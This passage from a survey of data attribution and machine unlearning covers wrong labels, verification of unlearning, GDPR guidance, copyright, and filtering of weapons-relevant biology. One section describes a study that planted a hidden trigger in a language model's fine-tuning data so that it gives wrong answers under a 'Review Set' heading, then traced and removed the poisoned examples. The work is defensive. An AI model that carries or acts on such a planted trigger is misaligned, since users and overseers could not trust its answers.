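The smaller accuracy changes may not be reliable. Removing only the top-ranked 1% of images lowered accuracy for every method, including gradient similarity with the correct class's score, even though 99.5% of the images it removed had wrong labels. Li and colleagues attribute this to the instability of such a small selection. But removing a random 1% of the images lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, while removing a random 10% lowered it by only 1.7, and it is hard to see why removing fewer images would lower accuracy more. Chance differences between training runs probably account for a point or two. It is safer to compare each method with random removal of the same number of images. TracIn's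 best result was 4.9 points better than random removal at 10%.

An engineer could choose a combination by deliberately mislabeling some examples and seeing which combination finds them. Software libraries make it easier to try several. *dattri* (2024) puts many attribution methods behind one interface, and *dattri-LLM* (2026) is built for language models, with scores that its developers test against retraining. Scoring groups of examples instead of single ones can also save time. In *Generalized Group Data Attribution* (2024), grouping made one version of the influence function better at finding wrong labels with BERT and about ten times faster.

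### Measuring the part of the answer that is wrong

A language model's reply may be wrong in only one part. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on 5,000 school science questions from ScienceQA, each with an explanation and an answer. In 500 of these examples, they changed the answer to a wrong one. In one case, a sensible explanation of why a car key is about two inches long was followed by the answer "2 feet". In another 500, they kept the right answer but replaced the explanation with one from a different question.

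The best measure for finding wrong answers was poor at finding wrong explanations, and vice versa. For wrong answers, measuring the answer's score or its margin over the other choices gave AUPRC values from 0.64 to 0.94, depending on the attribution method. Measuring the loss on the explanation gave 0.11 to 0.13, about chance level. For wrong explanations, gradient similarity reached 0.596 with the loss on the explanation and 0.242 with the answer margin. The same reversal appeared in two other language models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

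The loss on the whole reply worked better for finding the training examples behind wrong explanations than those behind wrong answers. This loss is an average over every token (a word or piece of a word) in the reply. The answer is one token and the explanation has dozens, so a change in the answer barely changes the average. An engineer who uses this default measure would mostly find training examples that affect the wording of the explanation, even when the complaint is that the model chose B instead of A.

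### A planted trigger

In a harder test, Li and colleagues taught the same model to answer wrongly only under certain conditions. Of the 5,000 training examples, 500 had a "Review Set" heading and a note about a "calibration protocol" in the question, followed by a wrong answer. Another 500 had the note under a different heading, followed by the right answer. After fine-tuning, the model gave the planted wrong answer to 80.9% of test questions with both the "Review Set" heading and the note, while its accuracy on the other questions stayed at about 94%.

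When applied to the score of the planted answer, TracIn ranked the responsible examples well, with an AUPRC of 0.872. After the researchers removed its top 500 examples (10% of the data) and fine-tuned the original model again, the rate of planted answers fell to 5.3%. Removing exactly the 500 planted examples brought it to 5.0%. Accuracy on normal questions hardly changed.

This repair did not require a complete list either. TracIn's 500 examples included 84% of the planted ones, so about 80 stayed in the training data, evidently too few to teach the behavior. Gradient similarity with the same measure caught only 22% of the planted examples, twice what random selection would catch. Removing its selections did not help, and the retrained model still gave planted answers 79.5% of the time. The remaining 390 or so planted examples were enough to teach the trigger, much as Q is enough to teach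 the fact without P. A better-than-chance ranking may therefore produce no visible improvement, and an engineer could wrongly conclude that the removed examples had nothing to do with the fault.

A useful ranking also depended on reproducing the fault. When Li and colleagues measured behavior on the same questions without the trigger, no combination of method and measure scored above 0.309. An engineer who has a user's complaint but not the prompt that produced the fault would have trouble getting a useful ranking.

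### Repeated facts and distracting documents

Real training data often state the same fact in many wordings. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built the Controlled Attribution Benchmark to test how this repetition affects attribution. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, on invented facts that it could not have learned elsewhere. One task taught it made-up functions that each return a constant value. The other taught it rules for sorting objects into two queues, such as sending a suitcase to the "Birch" queue if it has a red strap.

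The researchers could then change one property of the data at a time. They varied the number $N$ of documents stating each fact from 1 to 50. For the function task, they could also add distractors, single lines that copied the format of the test question and gave the same answer for a different function. They scored each attribution method by its recall, the share of a fact's $N$ documents that appeared in the method's top $N$.

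The methods that had worked best did worse when each fact had more documents. On the function task, the recall of TRAK, which compares compressed gradients, fell from 0.88 with one document per fact to 0.07 with fifty. The recall of EK-FAC, the version of the influence function that Grosse and colleagues used, fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Part of the decline may be because the model saw each document fewer times. Yu and colleagues kept the length of training roughly constant, so the model saw each document 200 times when there was one per fact, but only four times when there were fifty.

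Distractors did more damage, bringing TRAK's recall to about zero and lowering EK-FAC's average from 0.59 to 0.06. Each function had a unique name, so BM25, an ordinary keyword search, averaged 0.96 with distractors and 1.00 without them. Yu and colleagues count distractors as wrong answers, but they may not be wrong for the causal question. Training a model on lines with the test question's format and final answer could well make that answer more likely.

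They trace much of the poor recall to two features of the usual calculation. Most methods average over all the tokens in a document, though only a few of them state the fact. The loss also gives little weight to tokens that the model has already learned. If the model predicts a token with probability $p$, then

$$\nabla(-\log p) = (1-p)\,\nabla\!\left(-\log \frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

The left side is the gradient of the usual loss. At $p = 0.99$, the factor $1-p$ shrinks it to a hundredth of the gradient on the right. The token from which the model learned a fact can therefore get a score near zero.

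The researchers tested a remedy for each problem. One uses the gradient on the right, which leaves out the factor $1-p$. The other averages only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. For gradient similarity with distractors and fifty documents per fact, recall was 0.01 with neither remedy, 0.30 with the top-ten average alone, 0.35 with the new gradient alone, and 1.00 with both. The sorting rules remained difficult even with both remedies. EK-FAC's average recall on them rose from 0.19 to 0.55, and no other method exceeded 0.35. All the tests used one-token answers, so they give little evidence about faults that span a whole reply.

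The new gradient changes the question to how the model would respond to extra training with a different loss, rather than better approximating the original estimand. To test whether this helps predict the effect of removing data, Yu and colleagues used FTRACE-TREX, an existing collection of about 1.56 million training examples that state real facts. They chose 50 facts that a small language model had learned from it, removed the 11,522 highest-ranked examples for those facts, and retrained. Without any removal, retrained models got 86% of the facts right. Removing the examples that TRAK ranked highest lowered accuracy by 8 points with its usual score and by 40 with the new gradient. For EK-FAC, the drop grew from 30 points to 44. Keeping only the top ten tokens made little further difference.

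The researchers also removed every example that the collection lists as stating one of the 50 facts. This removed the same number of examples, but accuracy fell by only 9 points. Stating a fact is evidently different from causing a model to repeat it, so an engineer who deleted every known statement of a false claim might find that the model still repeats it.

The more effective removals did more damage elsewhere. Removing the examples that EK-FAC selected with the new gradient also lowered performance on other facts of the same kind by 15 points, probably because they included examples that taught the model how to answer that kind of question. An engineer removing a false birthplace this way could lose some correct ones, so the test after retraining should cover similar questions as well as the original fault.

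## What would show that a model has unlearned someone's data?

Unlearning has worked if no test can reliably tell the unlearned model from a retrained reference model, which is trained from scratch on only the retain set (the training data without P). P's author, who asked the company to delete P, cannot test the deletion by asking the model the same question again, as an engineer could to test a repair, because a model that never saw P may give the same answer after learning it from Q.

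### The formal standard

*Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (2019) put this requirement in a form borrowed from differential privacy, the mathematical study of how much a computation's results reveal about individual records. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, write it as two inequalities:

$$\Pr[\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D}),F)\in O] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D}\setminus F)\in O]+\delta$$

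$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D}\setminus F)\in O] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D}),F)\in O]+\delta$$

- $\mathcal{A}$ is the training procedure, $\mathcal{D}$ the full training set and $F$ the forget set. So $\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D})$ is the original model and $\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D}\setminus F)$ is a retrained reference model.
- $\mathcal{U}$ is the unlearning procedure, which turns the original model into the unlearned one.
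- $O$ is any set of possible models, such as all those that complete a certain private sentence correctly. The inequalities must hold for every such set and every forget set.
- $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) limits how far the two probabilities can differ as a ratio.
- $\delta$ (delta) is a small extra allowance for exceptions.

Suppose that 2% of retrained models would complete the private sentence. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.001$, at most 2.3% of unlearned models may do so. With the same $\delta$, the limit is 5.5% for $\varepsilon = 1$. For $\varepsilon = 5$ it is above 100%, so the guarantee does not restrict this behavior. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, the two distributions are identical and the unlearning is exact.

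The second inequality limits excessive forgetting. Suppose that 95% of models retrained on Q and R would state the fact. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.001$, at least 86% of unlearned models must state it. A model that never stated it would have lost something it could have learned from Q.

The inequalities compare probabilities over many possible training runs, rather than two files of parameters. Training involves chance, so a company that twice retrained from scratch without the person's data would get two different files, and a rule that the unlearned file must match a retrained one would reject honest retraining. The drawback of comparing probabilities is that any actual model is a single draw from its distribution, which is not enough to show whether the inequalities hold.

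Georgiev and colleagues point out that any distribution of useful models can serve as the reference, provided that it does not depend on the forget set. The reference doesn't have to come from the original training recipe.

### Forgetting too little or too much

A low influence score for P does not meet this standard, because each score covers only one measure of behavior and the standard covers everything a model might do. P can also have a very low score when the model has memorized it word for word, because P's gradient is then close to zero.

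Poor performance on the forget set isn't enough either. Many unlearning methods start from the trained model and raise its loss on the forget set while keeping its loss on the retain set low. The loss on each forgotten example should rise to the level it would have in a retrained model, then stop. That level differs between examples, and it may be barely higher than the original loss if the retain set contains similar examples. The developer doesn't know the right level for each example, which Georgiev and colleagues call the missing targets problem. When they applied a popular method called SCRUB to an image classifier, the losses on different images reached the right level at different times, and further training pushed many of them past it.

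Membership inference tests can miss this kind of damage. In these tests, an attacker tries to tell examples that the model has unlearned from examples that it never saw. A useless classifier that answers at random passes because it treats both alike. Georgiev and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing 100 unlearned models with 100 retrained ones. For each input, they calculate how far apart the two groups' distributions of margins are. The result is zero if the distributions match, and it rises if unlearning has removed too little or too much.

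### Building models so that removal is exact

Retraining from scratch meets the standard by definition. Bourtoule and Chandrasekaran proposed a way to retrain only part of a system. They split the training set into shards, train a model on each one independently, and combine the models' responses to answer a question. To delete P, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained P. Each model also trains on its shard one slice at a time, and the developer saves a copy before adding each slice, so retraining can resume from the last copy saved before P was added.

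With 20 equal shards, one deletion takes at most about a twentieth as much computation as full retraining. The saving shrinks if requests arrive together, because a hundred deletions scattered at random over 20 shards would usually affect every shard. Sharding can also make the system less accurate, because each model learns from only a small part of the data.

In *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?*, Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. They start from a fixed base model and train a separate component for each source of data, such as one artist's portfolio. Most of a component is a LoRA, a small set of adjustments to the base model's parameters. When a user enters a prompt, each source gets a score for how relevant the prompt is to its data, and a fixed rule turns the scores into weights for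 combining the components. To remove an artist, the developer discards that artist's component and recombines the rest.

Murata and colleagues prove that deleting an artist's component gives exactly the model that someone would have built without the artist, under three conditions. The shared settings must stay the same whichever sources are present. Each component must depend only on its own source. Generation must use only the remaining components, the shared settings, the prompt and the random noise. The last two conditions are easy to break by accident. For example, a program that chooses the weights still carries the removed artist's influence if it was trained on all the sources. When the researchers tried such a program, its weights differed from those of a properly rebuilt system in every image.

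The researchers checked 72 removals for each of seven ways of combining the components. Every result matched, bit for bit, that of a model assembled separately from the remaining components. This shows that the combining step leaves no trace of the removed source. The remaining components carry no trace of it either, because the researchers trained each one on a single source.

Exactness did not reduce quality in their main test, which used four virtual artists and five invented characters. The best combination drew the requested character in a suitable artist's style in 64% of images, compared with 21% for a single LoRA trained on all the data. But they designed the prompts to need two sources at once, which favors a system that can pick out the relevant ones. The guarantee also doesn't cover the base model's training data, so an artist whose pictures were in that data could not have them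 removed this way. Nor can the method separate the sources in a model that has already learned from all of them together.

### Approximating the retrained model

Most existing models do not have separable parts, so developers use approximate methods. Some have a proof that they satisfy the two inequalities for a stated $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* gives such a proof for linear classifiers with a convex loss. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to verify unlearning, describes a common design that uses the inverse Hessian to cancel the deleted data's contribution to the parameters. The influence function uses the same calculation. Some methods then add random noise to hide the remaining error.

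The earlier example with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 shows why this can work for simple models. When someone removes a number $x$ from a set of $n$ numbers with mean $\bar{x}$, the influence function's estimate of the new mean is off by

$$\frac{|x-\bar{x}|}{n(n-1)}$$

Removing 10 leaves an error of $6/12 = 0.5$. In a set of 1,000 numbers, removing a number equally far from the mean would leave an error of about 0.000006, small enough for very little noise to hide. Such a proof usually assumes a single best set of parameters, which neural networks don't have.

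In 2024, Georgiev and colleagues used data attribution to supply the missing targets. They trained many models on random portions of the data and used the results to estimate a coefficient $\beta_i(q)$, which is the amount that training example $i$ adds to the model's output on input $q$. They could then predict what a model retrained without the forget set would output:

$$\hat{B}(q) = B(q;\theta_{\mathcal{D}}) - \sum_{i\in F}\beta_i(q)$$

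Finally, they fine-tuned the original model until its outputs matched these predictions on the forget set and on a sample of the retain set.

The researchers tested the fine-tuning step by itself on image classifiers, using the real outputs of retrained models as targets. It took less than 5% of the computation of full retraining, while training a new model to the same quality on the forget set took more than 60%. Predicted outputs worked nearly as well as real ones, and earlier methods often did worse than leaving the model alone. The computation figures exclude the one-time work of estimating the coefficients, for which the researchers trained between 1,000 and 40,000 models. An attribution method that took a thousandth of the computation also worked, though less well.

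Adding up coefficients can still give the wrong target when documents duplicate each other. In the all-or-nothing version of the three-document example, suppose each random portion includes each document with probability one half. The model states the fact in every portion that includes P and in half of those that don't, so P's coefficient is 0.5, and so is Q's. If both are removed, the predicted output is 0, which is correct. If only P is removed, the predicted output is 0.5, but a model retrained on Q and R would state the fact every time. Fine-tuning the model to 0.5 would therefore make it forget too much.

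### What the parameters can prove

None of this helps P's author check what the company did. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that even having the finished parameters would not be enough. Different batches can have the same average gradient and so produce the same training step. With the loss $\tfrac12(\theta-x)^2$, for example, a batch containing 1 and 3 moves $\theta$ exactly as far as a batch containing only 2. Likewise, if P and Q are identical, a run that used P at some step ends with the same parameters as a run that used Q there. The same parameters could therefore come from training on P or from never using it. The same is true of copies saved during training.

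Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is a property of a procedure, and that the only checkable claim a company can make is that it ran a particular procedure. They suggest using verifiable computation, which gives technical proof of how someone carried out a calculation. Checking such a proof would probably take too much computation for an ordinary user, so they propose that a trusted regulator do it. They extend the argument to attribution, since identifying which data caused a failure from a model's parameters requires some assumption about the training process.

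Later researchers questioned how often this ambiguity matters in practice. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) reports that known substitutions of one batch for another leave much larger errors than rerunning the same calculation does. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves, under some assumptions about the data, that a suitable substitute is extremely unlikely to turn up by chance. A detailed training record may therefore be good evidence, though not proof. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes zero-knowledge proofs, which would let a company prove that it had carried out the unlearning without revealing the data.

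### Testing the procedure

Evidence that a company ran an unlearning procedure is useful only if the procedure works. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) tests this by running training and unlearning many times. In each run, the auditor trains a model on the retain set (the data that is not to be unlearned) and a random half of some candidate batches, then unlearns that half. The auditor examines the resulting model and guesses which candidate batches it was trained on. After perfect unlearning, the guesses would be right about half the time.

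A better success rate sets a lower bound on $\varepsilon$. Take two candidate batches and suppose that $\delta = 0$. Whichever batch the model unlearned, its distribution must be within a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$ of the reference, so the two possible distributions are within a factor of $e^{2\varepsilon}$ of each other. If the auditor guesses correctly with probability $p$, then

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\le e^{2\varepsilon}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \varepsilon\ge\tfrac12\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

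Guessing correctly 90% of the time would show that $\varepsilon$ is at least 1.1. With more batches the bound can go much higher, because a long series of correct guesses is less likely to be luck.

Sarmasarkar and colleagues audited several methods on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, and on the text of Shakespeare's plays. The table gives the lower bounds on $\varepsilon$ for three methods that had no valid guarantee in these tests.

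| Method | Photographs, forget set chosen at random | Photographs, forget set from mostly separate classes | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian-based update with noise | 142.5 | 10 | 4.2 |
| Raising the loss on the forget set | 79.5 | 86 | 0.2 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 81.5 | 84 | 16.1 |

The Hessian-based method has a proof, but it holds only for convex losses, and a neural network's loss is not convex. The proof evidently gave no protection here.

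The numbers are so large partly because the guarantee covers the deletion of many images at once. For the photographs, the auditor made 3,000 guesses in each run, each about a single image. By the auditors' formula, a bound of 142.5 corresponds to about 71% correct guesses, and a bound of 80 to about 66%. These rates show a clear leak but leave plenty of doubt about any one image. The network's classification accuracy would have been misleading, because after fine-tuning on the retain set it classified 59% of the randomly chosen forgotten images correctly, close to its 53% on images it had never seen.

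Methods with valid guarantees did much better. One of them, model clipping, adds noise at each step and keeps the parameters within a fixed distance. The audit's bounds on $\varepsilon$ for this method were close to zero, even at settings where its guarantee allowed an $\varepsilon$ of 100,000. An $\varepsilon$ that large guarantees almost nothing, so either the method unlearns far better than its proof shows or the audit was too weak to detect the leak. The audit of model clipping also had a lower ceiling. With six batches of 750 images and 100 runs, even perfect guessing would have shown an $\varepsilon$ of only about 3.2. The auditors chose large batches because these methods limit the effect of small ones too tightly for an auditor to detect.

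They then tried two methods on much simpler models. With a guarantee of $\varepsilon = 100$, the lower bounds were between about 1 and 11. An audit like this can therefore expose a bad procedure, but a low bound doesn't show that the procedure is good. The main results also assume $\delta = 0$, although many guarantees allow a small positive $\delta$.

### Evidence about one person's request

P's author would still want evidence about P. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) calls this auditability and adds it to three more familiar tests. The paper evaluates eleven unlearning methods on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors. The table shows how many methods passed each test.

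| Test | What it measures | Pass | Partial | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | How much of the correct answer is missing from replies about forgotten authors | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Retention | How much of the correct answer appears in replies about the other authors | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Leakage | Whether an outsider can tell from the replies which authors the model has unlearned | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Auditability | Whether the company can tell the forget set from the retain set by comparing the original and unlearned models | 8 | 0 | 3 |

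No method passed all four. The methods NPO, PDU and UNDIAL failed only on retention. DPO failed only on leakage, because it teaches the model to reply that it doesn't know, and those replies reveal which authors it has unlearned. In the largest model tested, with 8 billion parameters, DPO and three other methods retained more than 97% of the correct answers. But their leakage scores were 0.71 or lower, where 1 means an outsider can do no better than chance.

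The main measure of auditability is the average gap between the two models' log probabilities for the correct answer:

$$G=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\log p_{\text{original}}(y_t)-\log p_{\text{unlearned}}(y_t)\right]$$

Here $y_t$ is the answer's $t$-th token, and $T$ is the number of tokens. The auditability score is the AUROC when $G$ is used to separate the forget set from the retain set. Tiwary and colleagues also calculated three alternatives to $G$ and used whichever separated the two sets best for each method, which somewhat inflates the scores.

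A high score shows that the model changed more on the forget set than elsewhere, but not that it changed by the right amount. In the smooth version of the three-document example, retraining without P lowers the probability of the fact from 99.8% to 95.0%, a gap of only 0.05 in log probability. Damaging the model so that the probability falls to 1% would give a gap of 4.6. The damaged model would therefore score much higher than the retrained one, which might even fail the test.

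### A remedy that keeps the original model

Tiwary and colleagues propose a two-stage remedy for methods that leave no clear gap. First, they train the unlearned model further to widen $G$ on the forget set while keeping it near zero on the retain set. Then the original model drafts a reply to each user's question, and the system compares the two models' probabilities for the draft. If the gap is too large, the system rejects the draft and tries again without the rejected words.

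With the 8-billion-parameter model and the largest forget set, this raised the average retention score from 0.63 to 0.96 and the average leakage score from 0.75 to 0.99. The results were worse on MUSE, a benchmark built from news articles and books. Average retention on the news articles fell from 0.57 to 0.38 because the system rejected correct answers about material it should have kept. The researchers attribute this to overlap between the forget and retain sets.

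The remedy improves retention on TOFU because the original model still writes every reply and the unlearned model serves only as a filter. The company therefore has to keep and run the parameters it trained on the forget set. This does not meet the standard of retraining, although it may satisfy someone who only wants the system to stop repeating a fact. Georgiev and colleagues, who considered correcting a model's outputs without changing its parameters, noted that privacy may require deleting the original model. The auditability score also becomes weaker evidence once someone has trained the model to produce it, because a high score may then show only that the extra training worked. Passing tests of its outputs does not establish that a model has changed.

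Tiwary and colleagues assume that the company keeps both sets of parameters secret. They warn that someone who obtained either set might be able to use the widened gap to recover the data the user asked the company to delete, so the method would be dangerous for models that anyone can download.

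## Does retraining without the data remove what the model can say?

Retraining without the data does not necessarily remove what the model can say. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) deleted passages that a language model could reproduce from its training data, then trained a new model from scratch on the remaining text. The new model still reproduced about 40% of the deleted passages word for word. This counts as complete success at unlearning when the standard is a model retrained without the deleted data, because the new model is exactly that.

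### Passages that survived deletion

Liu and colleagues trained four language models, with about 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on the same 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text. They took the first 50 tokens of every training document, gave each model the first 25, and checked whether it reproduced the next 25 exactly, choosing the most likely token at each step. The smallest model completed 76,648 passages and the largest 175,813. For each model, the researchers deleted the passages it had completed from the training data and trained a new model of the same size.

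The amount of text deleted depended on the matching rule. The narrowest rule deleted a 50-token stretch only if it exactly matched one of the passages. This removed about 0.05% of the training text, and models trained on the rest could still complete up to 40% of the passages. The broadest rule deleted any 50-token stretch that shared five consecutive tokens with any of the passages. This removed 31% of the training text, and the new models completed only about 1% of the passages. These shares varied little with model size.

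Near-copies explain much of the 40%. A search of the original training data found near-copies of every passage in a small random sample of the survivors. The narrowest rule misses a copy that differs by a single token. Many survivors came from websites that fill in a template. One genealogy site uses the same questions about origins, crest and coat of arms for the Irish McSweeney family and the English Ragsdales. A model trained on enough of these pages can complete the McSweeney page without having been trained on it.

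The passages that survived the broadest rule were mostly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. Models trained on other data could complete a larger share of these than of the passages that survived the narrower rules, which suggests that completing them didn't require knowledge of the deleted text. Liu and colleagues found no passage that a model seemed to have composed creatively.

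So the 40% mostly reflects how repetitive the web is. It is a share of the passages that the first model could already complete. Those passages all came from the beginnings of web pages, which are probably more formulaic than most writing, so the figure for private letters or chapters of a novel could be much lower. But these models are small by current standards, and a larger one might reconstruct more from similar text.

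### Removal and suppression

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, separate two goals that people call unlearning. Removal eliminates the influence of particular training data on the model's parameters. Suppression makes particular outputs less likely, for example through extra training or a filter that checks each reply before the user sees it. One can write the two goals as

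$$\text{removal:}\;\; \theta' \sim \mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D}\setminus F) \qquad\qquad \text{suppression:}\;\; \Pr[R(x)\in Y]\le\tau \;\text{ for every prompt } x$$

The first condition is exact unlearning of the forget set $F$, with $\theta'$ as the new model. In the second, $R(x)$ is the system's reply to prompt $x$, $Y$ is the set of unwanted replies, and $\tau$ is the highest acceptable probability of getting one. A system can meet either condition without the other, because only the first involves $F$ and only the second involves $Y$. A filter around the original model may suppress unwanted replies without removing anything. Retraining without P achieves removal, but in the smooth version of the three-document example the model still states the fact with a probability of 95.0%. Getting that below 1% would require cutting the total weight on the copies from 2 to about 0.003, which means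 removing practically every copy.

A developer who wants to suppress outputs by retraining therefore has to work out $F$ from $Y$, which can be hard. In Bogen and colleagues' Spider-Man example, deleting the copyrighted pictures leaves photographs of people dressed as Spider-Man for Halloween. Deleting everything about comic books, spiders and the colors red and blue might work, but would damage the model in many other ways. Even a deleted phone number could reappear, because the model has learned what phone numbers look like. They put "gold standard" in quotation marks when they write about retraining because retraining deals only with information that someone can point to in the training data.

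### A personal deletion request

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, under certain conditions, to have a company erase their personal data. Bogen and colleagues describe the application of this right to trained models as still under debate. Regulators have since given fairly detailed guidance that includes both removal and suppression.

Whether the GDPR applies to a trained model depends on what people can get out of it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, set out the test in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). Under this test, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that someone could extract the data from it or obtain the data, intentionally or not, through queries. This has to be assessed against every means that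 anyone is reasonably likely to use. If a company can show that its model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running the model, even if the company broke the law in training it.

The EDPB says that if a company has trained a model on personal data unlawfully, regulators may order it to erase part of the dataset or, where that is impossible, the whole dataset or the model itself. The order must be proportionate, and regulators may take into account that the company could retrain instead.

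In *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2024), the French regulator CNIL tells companies that still have their training data to consider retraining unless the burden would be disproportionate, which depends mainly on how sensitive the data are and what harm their disclosure could do. A company may retrain periodically to deal with many requests at once. It normally has one month to respond to a request, with a possible extension of two months, and must then give its users the updated model. According to PPC Land's trade news report *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR*, the final recommendations require companies to put robust filters on outputs where retraining is disproportionate, preferably using general rules against revealing personal data instead of a list of the people who complained.

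CNIL also acknowledges that companies generally cannot tell which parameters of a neural network correspond to a particular person. It mentions influence functions as a possible future solution. For neural networks, however, influence functions poorly predict the effect of retraining without the data.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) are more recent but still a draft, open for comment until October 30, 2026. They warn that companies cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model. Under the guidelines, a company that collects sensitive data, such as health information or political opinions, despite trying to avoid it should delete the data from its datasets as soon as it finds them. If the model reveals the data anyway, the company should block those outputs immediately, for example with a stronger filter, and consider unlearning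 in the longer term. The EDPB adds that unlearning might replace filters or retraining if it could one day guarantee deletion.

The draft bases this partly on a court ruling that limited search engines' duties to what they are able to do. A commentary in the National Law Review calls the comparison weak, because a company cannot take one person's data out of a trained model and can only filter the model's output. This objection overlooks retraining, although few companies would retrain a large model for one person.

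The retrained reference model is the right standard for such a request if the person objects to the use of their data. Bogen and colleagues point out that when the problem is a lack of consent, suppressing outputs may be irrelevant, and that the model may go on making inferences about the person as long as these rest on data that the company processed with proper consent. The 40% result doesn't count against the standard in this case. Suppose someone never agreed to let a company train on their diary. Once the company replaces its model with one trained without the diary, the person has what they asked for, even if the new model can guess some of the sentences. A filter would not satisfy them, because the company would still be using a model that had learned from the diary.

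The company still has to find all of the data. If someone reposted the diary with a typo corrected, an exact-match search would miss that copy and the company would still be training on the diary. A deletion request can also be ambiguous. Bogen and colleagues note that a request to delete pictures of one person could cover family photographs or only those that show the person alone.

If the person's worry is disclosure, retraining may not be enough. Suppose P and Q both give the home address of P's author. The GDPR's right to erasure concerns data about a person, whoever wrote the document, so a request could cover Q as well, and removing both would probably keep the address out of the model. But Bogen and colleagues describe a case in which a user enters some public details about a person, and the model infers the person's state of health from what it learned about similar people. Retraining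 without that person's data would leave the inference intact, so the right standard is a limit on what the system reveals.

### Outputs that infringe copyright

Removing protected works from a model's training data does not settle whether its output infringes copyright. Under US law, an output may infringe if its expression is "substantially similar" to a protected work, and courts have no simple formula for deciding when it is. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licenses, which let others reuse them. None of these images is an unlicensed copy of a copyrighted picture of Mickey Mouse, but some are personal photographs that happen to include the character, for example from visits to Disney World. Given the prompt "Mickey Mouse", the model generates a recognizable Mickey, which might still infringe even though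 CommonCanvas is in effect a reference model trained without Disney's own pictures.

The retrained reference model is therefore the wrong standard for avoiding infringing outputs. Someone has to compare the outputs with the protected work. Suppressing outputs with a filter is closer to the goal, but no program can reliably apply the legal test of similarity, and a filter strict enough to catch every infringing picture would also block parodies and other lawful uses. The filter also has to recognize Mickey Mouse, so the system must keep information about the character even if the model has none.

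Retraining may also come up in court as evidence of what caused an output. An artist who sues has to prove copying. The developer might reply that the artist's work did not cause the output, because a model trained without it would have produced much the same picture. Bogen and colleagues call this reasoning tempting but incorrect, because the remaining data may include other copies of the work or pictures derived from it. In the all-or-nothing version of the three-document example, a developer could use the argument against the writers of both P and Q, since removing either text alone changes nothing. Both would lose, even though their texts were the only places the model could have learned the fact. The artist's opposite argument, that the output changes a lot without the work, is also weak if it rests on one retrained model, because chance in training could have changed the picture too.

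Some artists object to the training itself, whatever the outputs look like. Retraining without their work addresses that objection, as it does in the diary case. Training on copyrighted work may still be lawful in the United States as fair use.

### Dangerous knowledge

Someone who wants to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model usually doesn't object to any particular document. Much of the relevant information is harmless by itself. Bogen and colleagues note that one can derive the formulas of toxic molecules from high school chemistry, and few people would want a model that knows no chemistry. A developer can still try to remove a narrower subject, as O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did in *Deep Ignorance* with biology that might be relevant to weapons.

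They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. Their strong filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. For the filtered models, they repeated a little of the remaining text so that all models trained on the same number of tokens. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training.

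O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on fairly harmless biology questions that indicate how much a model knows about the subject. On the original multiple-choice test, always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and wrote a second test in which the model never sees the options together. The filtered models scored about the same as chance on the second test. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

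They also compared filtering with circuit breaking, a form of suppression that trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of a subject. Circuit breaking worked slightly better on the multiple-choice questions but was much less durable. Further training on unrelated encyclopedia text quickly undid it, but did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the removed subject. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens about that subject, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. Durability matters most for models that anyone can download, because users can leave out the output filter and train the model further.

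The filtered models still answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so a filtered model with a search tool might recover much of what the filter took out. Circuit breaking reduced this ability. Filtering and circuit breaking together did better than either alone, but no combination worked in every test.

Retraining worked well here, but matching a retrained model is still the wrong standard for safety. A model trained without the listed documents meets that standard even if it learned the same subject from documents nobody listed. A safety team has to test what the model can do, including after further training and with access to outside information. Another method that did equally well in those tests would be just as good, even if its model differed from every retrained one.

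The experiment has some limits. The models were weaker than others of their size, and a more capable model might infer more from the science that remains. The keyword list also removed a lot of text that was probably harmless. When O'Brien and colleagues used a second program to review the flagged documents in the final stage, nearly half passed.

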